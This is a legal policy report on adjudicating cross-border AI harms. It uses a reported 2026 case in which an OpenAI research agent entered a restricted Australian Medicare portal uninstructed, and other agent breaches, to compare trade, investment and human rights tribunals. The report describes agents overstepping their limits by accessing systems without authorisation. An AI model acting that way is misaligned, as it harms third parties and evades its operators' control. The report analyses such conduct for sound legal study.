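# Adjudicating cross-border AI harms: lessons from trade, investment and human rights tribunals

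## What happens now when an AI system does harm in another country?

Cross-border AI harm is damage that people, companies or governments in one country suffer from an AI system developed or run in another. It may be a data breach, a financial loss, a defamatory chatbot answer or a physical injury. At present, police, regulators and courts have to deal with it under national law, but their power largely stops at the border, and no international body has clear power to hear the complaint. International tribunals do exist for trade, foreign investment and human rights, and their record is the nearest thing to evidence on whether a tribunal for AI could work.

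An AI model is a trained program that takes in text or other data and produces an output. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, so that it can pursue a task over many steps without a person approving each one. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is whoever puts it to use. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model is its deployer, and may know very little about how the developer built it.

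### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, was both developer and deployer of an agent that broke into an Australian government website. The fullest chronology is in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried, and failed, to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance, provides this portal for researchers. The agent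 got in and retrieved both public and non-public data. (Many accounts date the breach to 18 June, which it still was in America.)

The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The government said the agent had reached no personal information. OpenAI's notice added that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or credentials, deleted anything or kept a way back in. The breach was small by the usual measures, but Australia got its first account of the damage from the company responsible for it.

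That account took 83 days to arrive. OpenAI missed the breach in June and only found it later, while searching through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its security team had a record of the incident by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia's address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability was real. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it nine days after the email.

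*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) names two other bodies that the agents visited, Victoria's health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. OpenAI judged that the approach to the Institute of Health and Welfare fell below its threshold for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". According to Information Age's summary, the tabled documents describe a failed attempt to access non-public data. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the developer chose the threshold and therefore which foreign agencies would be warned. In early October, OpenAI disclosed a further incident at the New South Wales national parks and wildlife service.

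Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare breach on 23 September, at a press conference in New York during the United Nations General Assembly. White, in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*, calls it the first publicly disclosed case of an agent entering a government website without human instruction. On the same day, AI developers were telling the UN Security Council that advanced models need safeguards. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September. The company said it had held back in August because it wanted to give a full account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It also said it had cut its research environments off from the live internet, so agents there now see only stored copies of web pages.

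On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology before a parliamentary committee on AI. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report, also covers evidence from Anthropic, a rival developer. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee that a search of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. Orr could not speak for Anthropic's customers, because the company has a "zero data retention" policy. The committee had no independent way to check either company's account of its own records.

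Meanwhile the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) had been running a review with the security agencies. On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, and it has since published the report. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI constructive after the first contact, but judged "the initial timeliness and method of disclosure" inadequate. It also criticised the government's own procedures, which suited malicious attacks but worked badly for an intrusion that nobody had ordered. The third recommendation is that the government consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, and the fourth concerns ways to encourage early reports, including of near misses.

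According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Australian ministers promised a dedicated AI safety regulator that could "enforce significant penalties" on companies that break mandatory security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents rapidly. Legislation is due in 2027.

### Other incidents in 2026

The Australian breaches were discovered only because of a later one. In July, during capability testing, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face announced the breach, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were behind it. OpenAI then searched its past runs and found the Medicare incident. It has since notified what it calls "dozens of third parties". Smalley and Greig also report a failed attempt on the US Department of Education's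 website, and a disclosure by Anthropic in July that its own agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three unnamed organisations.

Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, so if Hugging Face wanted compensation, an American court could hear the whole dispute and enforce its own judgment. If the companies were in different countries, each of those steps would be uncertain, and if someone else had deployed the system, Hugging Face would have to find that party too. Bot Mutiny also cites a report from the security site BleepingComputer about a Chinese-speaking attacker who used agents built on Anthropic's Claude against South Korean banks. The developer was in one country, the victims were in another, and the person who chose the targets was in a third, perhaps using a false name.

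### Going to the police

Unauthorised access to restricted data is a crime under Australian federal law, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison. Australia and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which obliges its members to outlaw illegal access to computers and to help one another investigate it. These laws are difficult to apply to an AI system's actions because both the Budapest and Australian offences require intent. The Australian offence also requires that the accused knew the access was unauthorised.

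In *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (Information Age, 2026), lawyer Blaine Hattie called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent has no legal personality, so it cannot legally hold an intention, and a prosecutor would have to prove the intention or knowledge of the company behind it. Australia's Criminal Code lets a court find a company's intention in the conduct of its board or senior managers, or in a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence. But this approach seems unlikely to succeed where the agent did something its operator had neither directed nor noticed.

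Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thought Australia should prosecute anyway, since OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the computer from the internet. That is a good argument that the company was careless, but the offence does not punish carelessness. Dana McKay of RMIT University came closer to the legal point when she objected to the word "misaligned" because developers build these models to overcome obstacles. A prosecutor could argue that a company which trains agents to get past obstacles, and then gives them access to the open internet, knows roughly what will happen. But knowing that some agent may someday break into something is different from knowing about this particular access to this portal.

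OpenAI has not been prosecuted over the incident, and The Guardian reported that it will face no criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). When reporters asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. The review's eighth recommendation addresses the gap with a possible "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply where a developer's model does harm and the developer "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Australia has had an offence of this type for foreign bribery since 2024. It would suit AI agents much better than an offence that depends on what the company knew, because prosecutors could focus on the precautions the company took. However, criminal laws are rarely retrospective, so a law that parliament passes in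 2027 is unlikely to apply to the events of June 2026.

### Suing at home

A civil claim seeks compensation instead of punishment. In both courts and international tribunals, the party that complains is the claimant and the party it complains about is the respondent. A forum is any body that hears a dispute and rules on it, whether a court, an arbitral tribunal, a panel or an expert committee. The forum must first have jurisdiction, the legal power to hear a particular claim against a particular respondent. It can then consider the merits, meaning who is right. A claimant who wins on the merits receives a remedy, usually damages or an order that the respondent do or stop doing something. Many cross-border cases fail on jurisdiction, so the forum never considers what happened.

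If Services Australia sued OpenAI over the portal, an Australian court would be the natural forum. Jurisdiction looks manageable, since Australian courts can hear claims against foreign companies over damage in Australia. The merits are a bigger problem. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* suggests that a person whose data an AI system has exposed might sue for serious invasion of privacy, and use discovery or a subpoena to get more information. Australia has had a specific right of action for this since June 2025, but only individuals can use it. They must show an intentional or reckless invasion of their own privacy, and aggregate spending figures are not about any particular person. Services Australia could still claim the cost of investigating and repairing the portal as a loss from negligence, but courts are slow to award damages for carelessness that caused only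 financial loss. The case would therefore be weak even if OpenAI had its headquarters in Sydney. If the agent had copied patients' records, millions of people might have had much stronger claims.

### Collecting the money abroad

If an Australian court did award damages, it could order the seizure of the respondent's assets in Australia, which might cover the award if the company did enough business there. To reach assets in California, the claimant would have to persuade an American court to enforce the judgment.

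Under the Hague Judgments Convention of 2 July 2019, the courts of each member state enforce civil judgments from the others without reopening the merits. The treaty took effect in September 2023, first between the European Union and Ukraine. As of mid-2025, Australia had not joined, and the United States had signed but not ratified it.

Even if both countries joined, the convention would do little for most victims of AI. Article 2 excludes privacy, defamation, intellectual property and most competition claims, among other subjects, as well as the activities of armed forces and law enforcement. A judgment over leaked medical records would probably fall under the privacy exclusion, one over a chatbot's false accusation under defamation, and one over copied books under intellectual property.

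The claims that remain must satisfy Article 5, which lists the required links between the dispute and the court that decided it. For harm outside any contract, the judgment must concern death, physical injury or damage to tangible property, and the act that directly caused the harm must have occurred in the country where the court sits, regardless of where the victim felt the effects. This works when neighbours across a border sue a factory in its home courts, but in cross-border AI cases the victim sues where the damage occurred, while the developer trained and ran the system elsewhere. A claimant might argue that an agent "acts" wherever the computer it breaks into is located. It is unclear how judges would treat this argument, and data on a server is in any case hardly tangible property. Article 5 has other openings, but most require the respondent to have agreed to the court's jurisdiction,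 argued the merits without objecting, or run a local branch whose activities gave rise to the claim. Local subsidiaries normally do not count as branches because they are separate legal persons.

Countries may enforce more foreign judgments under their own law than the convention requires, and American states often do. California, OpenAI's home state, has adopted a uniform act under which its courts generally enforce final foreign money judgments if the foreign court had proper jurisdiction over the respondent and the proceedings were fair. The act has no exclusion for privacy. An Australian award for actual losses would therefore have a reasonable chance of being enforced in California. Defamation is the main exception, because a 2010 federal statute bars American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American protections for speech. Against a developer in a country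 with no treaty and no comparable statute, the claimant might have to rely on the goodwill of the local courts.

Courts still generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule for the US Supreme Court in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." California's act does not cover fines or penalties, and the Hague Convention covers neither criminal nor administrative matters. So the "significant penalties" that Australia's new regulator is to impose will affect only companies with assets or business in Australia. This may be partly why the review's second recommendation advises the government to keep encouraging AI companies to set up research and safety work in the country "to maximise leverage". The reviewers do not mention enforcing fines, but a company's staff, contracts and bank accounts in Australia are what a regulator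 would need to enforce one.

### Suing in the developer's country

A claimant can avoid the collection problem by suing where the company has its assets. American courts have jurisdiction over a company in the state where it has its headquarters, and a judgment there needs no foreign approval. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, allows private suits as well as prosecutions, and its definition of a "person" includes government bodies. However, its access provisions mostly require intentional access, so the claimant would face Hattie's problem again. A negligence claim would avoid that problem, but courts would show the same reluctance to compensate financial loss. Suing in the US would also cost far more than the damage done to a statistics portal.

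An American court may also decline the case. Under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, a judge can dismiss a claim if a court in another country is better placed to hear it. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people, the Indian government sued the American chemical company Union Carbide in New York, arguing among other things that India's own courts were not equipped for a case of that size. In 1986 the judge sent the case to India, on condition that the company accept the jurisdiction of the Indian courts. Union Carbide settled in 1989 for $470 million, which many victims thought far too little. A claim over an AI agent has a stronger tie to America, because the decisions about training, safeguards and internet access were made there, whereas at Bhopal the plant, the operators and the wreckage were in India. Still, Bhopal shows that a government cannot count on a hearing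 in the respondent's home courts, even after mass casualties.

### Protesting to the other government

Unlike private victims, governments can complain to the developer's own government. They can make a diplomatic protest without permission from any court or tribunal, and at almost no expense. A state can also take up the claim of an injured citizen or company as its own, though normally only after the victim has tried the local courts. Either way, the complaint has legal force only if the other state has breached a duty of its own, and whether the United States owes one for a private developer's conduct is contested.

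Albanese said in November that he had taken his complaint to the company, telling OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the incident was unacceptable. Australia received an apology, a visit from an executive to answer questions, and changes to how OpenAI runs its experiments. The Bot Mutiny account of the November announcement, which draws on the Guardian, Reuters and the government's own releases, mentions no claim for compensation, though Services Australia may yet bring one. A smaller country, or a private company without a prime minister to raise the matter with Altman, would have had far less bargaining power.

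## How do the WTO, investment tribunals and human rights bodies decide cases?

A government with little bargaining power gains the most from a fixed procedure, in which a complaint goes ahead even if the other side doesn't want to discuss it. States have created such procedures for trade, investment and human rights disputes, and a completed case from each shows roughly how it works.

### A trade dispute at the WTO

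The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers agreements that limit its members' tariffs, subsidies and other trade barriers. Only a member government can bring a complaint, and only against another member, so a company that loses sales because of a foreign tariff has to persuade its own government to bring one.

In 2018 Colombia imposed extra duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, saying that exporters were selling them too cheaply. The European Union, which brings trade cases for its members, thought the duties broke WTO rules. In November 2019 it requested consultations, the confidential talks that begin every WTO dispute. A complainant normally has to allow 60 days for these talks before taking the case further. According to a WTO brochure for the organisation's 20th anniversary, members had by then brought nearly 500 disputes and resolved about half of them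 in bilateral talks.

The talks over the fries failed, so the EU asked the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, to set up a panel. A respondent can block the first request but not the second. At the second meeting, the body sets up the panel unless every member present agrees not to, which is unlikely because the complainant would have to agree too. In May 2026, India blocked China's first request for a panel on Indian technology tariffs and solar subsidies. The body granted China's second request despite India's protest that resources for disputes were limited, according to the advocacy group Third World Network.

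A panel usually has three members, many of them current or former trade officials. WTO staff propose the names, and neither side appoints a member of its own. If the parties cannot agree within 20 days, either can ask the Director-General to choose. The panel reads written submissions, holds hearings and sends the parties an interim report for comment before it finalises the ruling. The rules, which the Cato Institute (2019) quotes, generally give a panel six months and allow at most nine between its creation and the circulation of its report. Panels often take longer. The anniversary brochure gives about 14 months as typical, and the fries panel took about two years.

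Either party can appeal on points of law. The WTO's founders assigned these appeals to the Appellate Body, a standing bench of seven people whom the members appoint by consensus for four-year terms. Three of them were to hear each appeal within 90 days. A ruling takes legal effect when the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it. Adoption is automatic unless every member objects, including the one that won, and this has never happened. Under the system that the WTO replaced in 1995, a single objection could prevent adoption, so a losing government could block the ruling against it.

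The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so the EU and Colombia used the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), under which some members send appeals to arbitrators instead. Colombia appealed in October 2022, and by Christmas the arbitrators had confirmed that its duties broke WTO rules. This was the first appeal decided under the MPIA.

The EU won a recommendation that Colombia bring the duties into line with WTO rules. Neither the EU nor the exporters received any money, because WTO remedies apply to future conduct and do not compensate past losses. The WTO's own explanation of the system, *A unique contribution*, puts settling disputes ahead of passing judgement.

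The case took just over three years from first request to final award. The trade lawyer Robert Howse writes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that a case that goes through both levels can take up to three years. The caseload is now small. Members started 13 disputes in 2025 and 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). The WTO numbers its disputes in order, and SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026), a reposted WTO notice, concerns number 642. The WTO pays the panellists, while governments pay their own lawyers. Poorer members can get help from the Advisory Centre on WTO Law (ACWL), a legal-aid body in Geneva. By the end of 2025 the ACWL had assisted in 74 disputes, about a fifth of all those brought since it opened.

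### An investor's claim against a state

In investor-state arbitration, a foreign investor brings a claim directly against the host state, without needing its own government's help. CMS Gas Transmission, an American company, owned almost 30% of an Argentine pipeline operator. Argentina had promised that the operator could calculate its tariffs in US dollars and raise them with American inflation, but withdrew both promises as its economy collapsed around the turn of the century. CMS claimed compensation under the investment treaty between the United States and Argentina.

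An investor starts by notifying the state of the dispute. Many treaties then require a "cooling-off period" for negotiation, usually three to six months, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Overview of procedure in ICSID arbitration*. The investor can then file a request for arbitration. Most requests go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank institution in Washington, which charges a non-refundable fee of $25,000, according to the law firm Aceris Law. ICSID rejects only requests that are manifestly outside its jurisdiction. It registers the others within three weeks on average, according to its *Overview of an Arbitration*, and the tribunal decides any less clear-cut questions about jurisdiction.

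Investment tribunals have no permanent bench. Typically each side picks one arbitrator and the two sides try to agree on a third, who presides. If they cannot agree, or one side refuses to choose, ICSID fills the seat, as it did 88 times in 2025. The state and the company on the other side therefore each have much more influence over who judges the case than a WTO respondent has. The arbitrators are mostly private-practice lawyers and academics, and the parties pay their fees.

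ICSID registered the CMS claim in August 2001. The tribunal accepted jurisdiction in 2003, and in May 2005 it ordered Argentina to pay $133.2 million. Argentina could not appeal. The ICSID Convention allows only annulment, by a new committee of three, and on five grounds:

- ICSID or the parties did not constitute the tribunal properly.
- The tribunal manifestly exceeded its powers.
- An arbitrator was corrupt.
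- The tribunal seriously departed from a fundamental rule of procedure.
- The award did not state its reasons.

A mistake about the law is not on the list. In 2007 the annulment committee in the CMS case found errors of law in the way the tribunal had rejected Argentina's main defence, that the crisis had forced it to act. It said that a court of appeal would have had to reconsider the award. As it was not a court of appeal, it struck out one secondary finding and left the $133.2 million in place. By the end of 2025, tribunals had issued 523 awards under the Convention, and ICSID (2026) counts 26 that committees annulled, only nine of them in full. (When arbitration takes place outside ICSID, national courts at the legal seat can set an award aside, also on limited grounds.)

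ICSID is busier than the WTO. It handled a record 363 cases in the year to June 2026, including 60 new ones, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026* (2026). The worldwide total of investor–State cases is uncertain because the parties can keep a case secret. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, counted 1,463 known treaty cases by the end of 2025, with at least 56 filed that year (*Update on investor–State arbitrations*, 2026).

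Investors win less often than the system's reputation might suggest. Over ICSID's history, tribunals ruled at least partly for the investor in 49% of the cases they decided, and awarded no damages in 55%. HSF Kramer reports that the figures for the latest year were 37% and 70%, though one year's cases are too few to establish a trend. About a third of all ICSID arbitrations are settled or discontinued before any award.

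These cases are also slow and expensive. The average ICSID arbitration lasts 47 months from registration to conclusion. *Key Findings in 2021 Empirical Study* (2021), by the British research institute BIICL and the law firm Allen & Overy, found that investors spent $6.4 million on average and states $4.7 million, with roughly another $1 million for the tribunal. The medians were lower, at $3.8 million for investors and $2.6 million for states. Some claimants share the risk with an outside funder, and parties disclosed such funding in 12% of ICSID's new cases last year. But a claim for less than a few million dollars is seldom worth bringing, and repairing the Medicare statistics portal probably cost much less than that.

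### A complaint to a UN committee

Treaty bodies are committees of independent experts that monitor UN human rights treaties and, where the state has agreed, hear complaints from individuals. People can complain without paying a fee or hiring a lawyer. One treaty body, the Human Rights Committee, has 18 members. The states that belong to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights elect them for four-year terms. Members receive no salary and meet for a few weeks at a time.

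In May 2019 eight people from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait, off northern Australia, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that Australia had done too little to protect them from rising seas. Complainants must first exhaust national remedies, which means taking the matter as far as they can through their own country's courts, unless those remedies are ineffective or unreasonably slow. Australia argued that the islanders had not done this. They replied that Australian courts offered them no effective remedy, and the committee allowed the complaint to proceed.

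The rest of the procedure is almost entirely in writing. UN staff screen and register a complaint, the state replies, the complainant comments on the reply, and the committee deliberates in private. There is usually no hearing, and no witness faces cross-examination. A committee can ask the state to hold off on irreversible acts, such as a deportation, while it considers the case. The committees made such requests in 166 of the 306 cases they registered in 2025, according to the UN Human Rights Treaty Bodies' *HRTB Weekly Update* (2026).

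In July 2022, after 38 months, the Human Rights Committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to their homes, to private and family life, and to their culture. It called for compensation and better protection. Such decisions, called "views", are not formally binding, although the committee maintains that states must consider them in good faith. Neither side can appeal.

New complainants may wait much longer. At the end of 2025 the committees had 1,604 registered complaints pending, more than five times the number they had registered that year. Of these, 845 were ready for a decision and waiting on the committees. Another 616 complaints had passed a first screening and were waiting for further analysis or registration.

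Money is the main reason. *At a crossroads* (2026), by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, criticises a UN formula that pays for 1.3 hours of committee meetings per registered complaint but nothing for the work before registration, which averages 6.8 hours. ISHR reports that secretariat staff spend about a quarter of their time or less on individual complaints. It also reports that six committees had to cancel one of their three annual sessions in 2025, and that several shortened their meetings in early 2026. Complainants may not know where they stand in the queue. *UN Treaty Body Strengthening* (2026), by Finland's national human rights institution, describes information on pending cases as "almost impossible to find".

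### Binding judgments from the regional courts

Europe, the Americas and Africa have human rights courts whose judgments bind the states concerned. The busiest is the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which has one judge for each of the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. The Council's parliamentary assembly elects each judge from three candidates nominated by that state. Individuals, companies and organisations can apply directly once they have exhausted national remedies. The court can award compensation to successful applicants, though the sums are usually modest.

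Most important cases go to a chamber of seven judges. The losing side can ask for a rehearing before the Grand Chamber, which has 17, but the court grants few requests. States can also sue each other. The Irish Times (2026) reports that in 2025 the Grand Chamber held Russia accountable for widespread human rights abuses in Ukraine, in a case that Ukraine and the Netherlands brought.

Most applications to the European Court of Human Rights end without a judgment. The court's *Statistics* (2026) show that it decided 26,894 applications from January to October 2026, of which 3,687, about one in seven, ended in a judgment. It declared the other 23,207 inadmissible or struck them out. The court had reduced its backlog to 53,450 applications by the end of 2025, but new cases rose sharply and the backlog was back up to 59,800 by 31 October 2026. The court has had more success in speeding up its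 most important cases. It cut their average length from 64 months to 28 and is aiming for 18, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *‘Impact’ strategy cutting ECtHR’s backlog* (2026).

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights hears individual complaints only after a separate commission has examined them. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights accepts them directly only against the few states that have made a special declaration. Asia and the Pacific have no regional human rights court, so an Australian with a complaint has to rely on the UN committees.

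| | WTO | Investor-state arbitration | UN treaty bodies | European Court of Human Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Member governments | Foreign investors; also states, under some contracts | Individuals, and occasionally states | Individuals, companies, organisations and states |
| Against whom | Another member government | The state that hosts the investment; the investor, under some contracts | A state that accepts complaints | A member state |
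| Who picks the judges | The parties, from names that WTO staff propose, or the Director-General | One each, and a president by agreement or through ICSID | States that belong to the treaty | The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly |
| Appeal | On law only; unavailable since 2019 except by arbitration | None at ICSID, only annulment | None | Occasional rehearing by the Grand Chamber |
| What a winner receives | An order to change the measure, with nothing for past losses | Usually money | Non-binding views, often with a call for compensation | A binding judgment, often with modest compensation |

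### What an AI forum might copy

None of these forums would let Australia bring a claim against OpenAI over the Medicare breach. At the WTO, the European Court and the UN committees, the respondent is always a government. Investment treaties let companies sue states, but states can sue companies only in limited circumstances, mainly under contracts. ICSID notes that either the state or the investor can start a case under an arbitration clause in a contract between them. No contract with Services Australia covered OpenAI's agent when it entered the portal.

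The WTO's most useful feature is that a respondent cannot stall a case. If states agreed on minimum safeguards for AI developers, a similar procedure would let Australia complain that the United States was failing to enforce them, and the US could refuse a panel only once. A ruling that a country must tighten its rules would also affect every developer there, whereas damages against OpenAI would directly bind only OpenAI. However, Services Australia would recover none of its costs, and a private victim would need its government to bring the case.

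Direct claims, as in investment arbitration, would let a company such as a South Korean bank seek damages for losses from a foreign AI system without asking its own government for help. Investment arbitration lets investors bring claims against states, so an AI forum would have to change the procedure to let victims bring claims against developers, and it is unclear why a developer would consent. The forum would also need a cheaper procedure for small claims.

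If the agent had copied patients' medical records, the human rights model would matter most, because a patient could file a complaint without a lawyer or a large sum at stake. But a single breach could produce more claims than the UN committees receive in decades. An AI forum could quickly reject weak applications, as the European Court does, and would need a budget that grows with the number of complaints. It might also group claims from the same incident to establish the facts only once.

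All three models are slow. The disputes over the fries, the pipeline and the islands each took more than three years, and the islanders' complaint would have taken longer if they had first gone through the Australian courts. Howse doubts that litigation could have helped with the pandemic's restrictions on medical exports, which would have been in force for years before a ruling. AI developers change their systems faster than these bodies decide cases. OpenAI cut its research environments off from the live internet within three weeks of emailing Services Australia, so an order to do so would have come years too late. A claim for compensation could still be decided years later, as long as someone had preserved the records of what the agent did.

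## Which international duty would the harm breach, and who would answer for it?

A claimant also needs a rule that the respondent has broken. International law consists mostly of obligations between states and places very few duties directly on companies. Australia therefore could not simply argue before an international forum that OpenAI had broken international law by entering the Medicare portal. It would have to argue that the United States had, either because the agent's conduct counted as the state's own or because the American government had failed to take care. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in legal liability for AI agents, especially for model developers.

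### When an act counts as the act of a state

Lawyers call the rules on this question attribution. The standard statement of them is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as customary international law, unwritten rules that bind all states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Australia said in 2020 that these rules apply to states' behaviour in cyberspace. Its statement appears in *Scenario 02*, a worked example from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia.

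A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Intent or damage is necessary only if the obligation requires it. In its commentary on the articles on state responsibility, the International Law Commission (2001) gives the example of genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a group. But a state that has promised in a treaty to pass a law breaches the treaty by not passing it, even if nobody suffers.

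Four of the articles on attribution matter most here:

- Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, armed forces, courts and legislatures, at both national and local level.
- Article 5 covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise public authority, such as a private company that runs a prison, while they are exercising it.
- Article 8 covers people and companies that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.
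- Article 11 covers private conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own.

If a police officer exceeds orders, the state is still responsible under Article 7. Holding a state responsible for private actors under Article 8 is much harder. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, ruled on American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had financed, trained and equipped them, but the court held that this did not make their abuses acts of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the US had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

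OpenAI's agent fits none of the four articles. The company sells services to the US government, including under a defence contract worth up to $200 million that it won in 2025, but a supplier is not a state organ, and research into medical spending is not an exercise of public authority. To use Article 8, Australia would need evidence that American officials told OpenAI to enter the portal or controlled the run in which the break-in happened. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in at the time, so it is hard to see how a government could have directed it. Nothing on the public record suggests that Washington has adopted the breach as its own. Most accidents with a company's agents would also fall outside the four articles.

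The answer changes if a government runs the agent itself. The International Law Commission notes that a state can act only through people, so an "act of the State" must involve some human action or omission. A tribunal could examine the conduct of the officials who deployed the agent, so it would not have to treat the agent itself as an official. If an American intelligence agency had released the same agent onto the open internet, the decision to release it would be an act of the United States, and the government would struggle to escape responsibility by arguing that the agent had gone beyond its task.

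### Does a violation of sovereignty require intent?

In that situation, Australia's most obvious complaint would be that the US had violated its sovereignty, meaning its authority over its own territory and government. Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, discusses a similar case. A state uses an AI model to defend itself, and the model, without its deployers' knowledge, mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. Van Benthem asks whether breaching the duty to respect sovereignty requires intent, or whether a state can do so by accident. Van Benthem cites the Australian and Hugging Face breaches as signs of the risk, but notes that these involved companies and that disputes between states may come later.

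Van Benthem relies on the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential study of cyber law by independent experts. According to the manual, a state can violate another state's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity, or by interfering with or taking over its government functions. Van Benthem assumes this duty exists, but some governments deny it. Britain has argued since 2018 that sovereignty is a general principle, not a standalone rule that a cyber operation can breach. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, explains the disagreement as a trade-off in which a state that rejects the rule keeps more freedom to operate abroad but gives up some protection against operations by others.

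Governments that accept the rule disagree about how much it takes to break it. CCDCOE's *Scenario 08* finds no agreed criteria or threshold for remote operations. France, which has the strictest position, considers any unauthorised penetration of its systems by another state a breach, according to CCDCOE's *Scenario 01*, and Iran has argued something similar. The Government of Denmark's *Denmark’s Position Paper* favours assessing an operation's nature and effects case by case, and does not require coercion. This does not settle van Benthem's question, because coercion is different from intent, but a test based mainly on effects leaves a state less room to plead accident.

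*Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (International Law Blog, 2026) argues that the opacity and autonomy of AI systems can make it impossible to establish what anyone intended, and that the law should look to effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability instead. The best reason to agree is that an intent requirement would reward states for using unpredictable systems. The main objection is that a test of effects alone could make a state responsible for an accident that no careful official would have expected. Requiring foreseeability seems a sensible middle course, though governments have not agreed on it.

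On the French view, a state that did what OpenAI's agent did would have violated Australia's sovereignty as soon as it got into the portal. The outcome is less clear under an effects test, because the agent did the portal little or no damage. But the agent belonged to a company, and CCDCOE requires attribution to a foreign state for this type of claim. Whether private actors can violate sovereignty on their own is disputed.

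### The duty to prevent harm abroad

States must also answer for omissions, which the International Law Commission says have led to at least as many claims as actions. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ did not attribute the initial attack to Iran. It held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy, and for the occupation once its leaders had endorsed it.

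The duty to prevent harm in other countries developed mainly through disputes about pollution. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Canada paid $350,000 for the early damage and agreed to arbitrate the rest. The tribunal awarded the United States another $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 it held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, and it required "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. It also held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and limited the smelter's emissions.

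One part of the Trail Smelter case would be awkward for Australia. The United States had also claimed the cost of investigating the fumes, as compensation for a violation of its sovereignty. The tribunal refused because the two countries had agreed to arbitrate only the damage the smelter had caused. Most of what Services Australia spent on the Medicare breach probably also went on investigating it.

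In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised foreign companies to build mills on the river between the two countries. The ICJ ruled in 2010 that a state must use all the means at its disposal to stop activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. The state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and monitor private operators. The court found that Uruguay had broken a treaty by approving the mills without first notifying Argentina, but that Argentina had not proved that the one working mill had harmed the river. It considered its declaration of the breach a sufficient remedy and awarded no money.

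In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied the duty to greenhouse gases in an advisory opinion, which does not bind states as a judgment does but carries great weight as a statement of the law. The court held that the duty applies even when the harm comes from the combined acts of many states and private companies, and when it is difficult to work out any one state's share. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covered only direct harm from one state to another.

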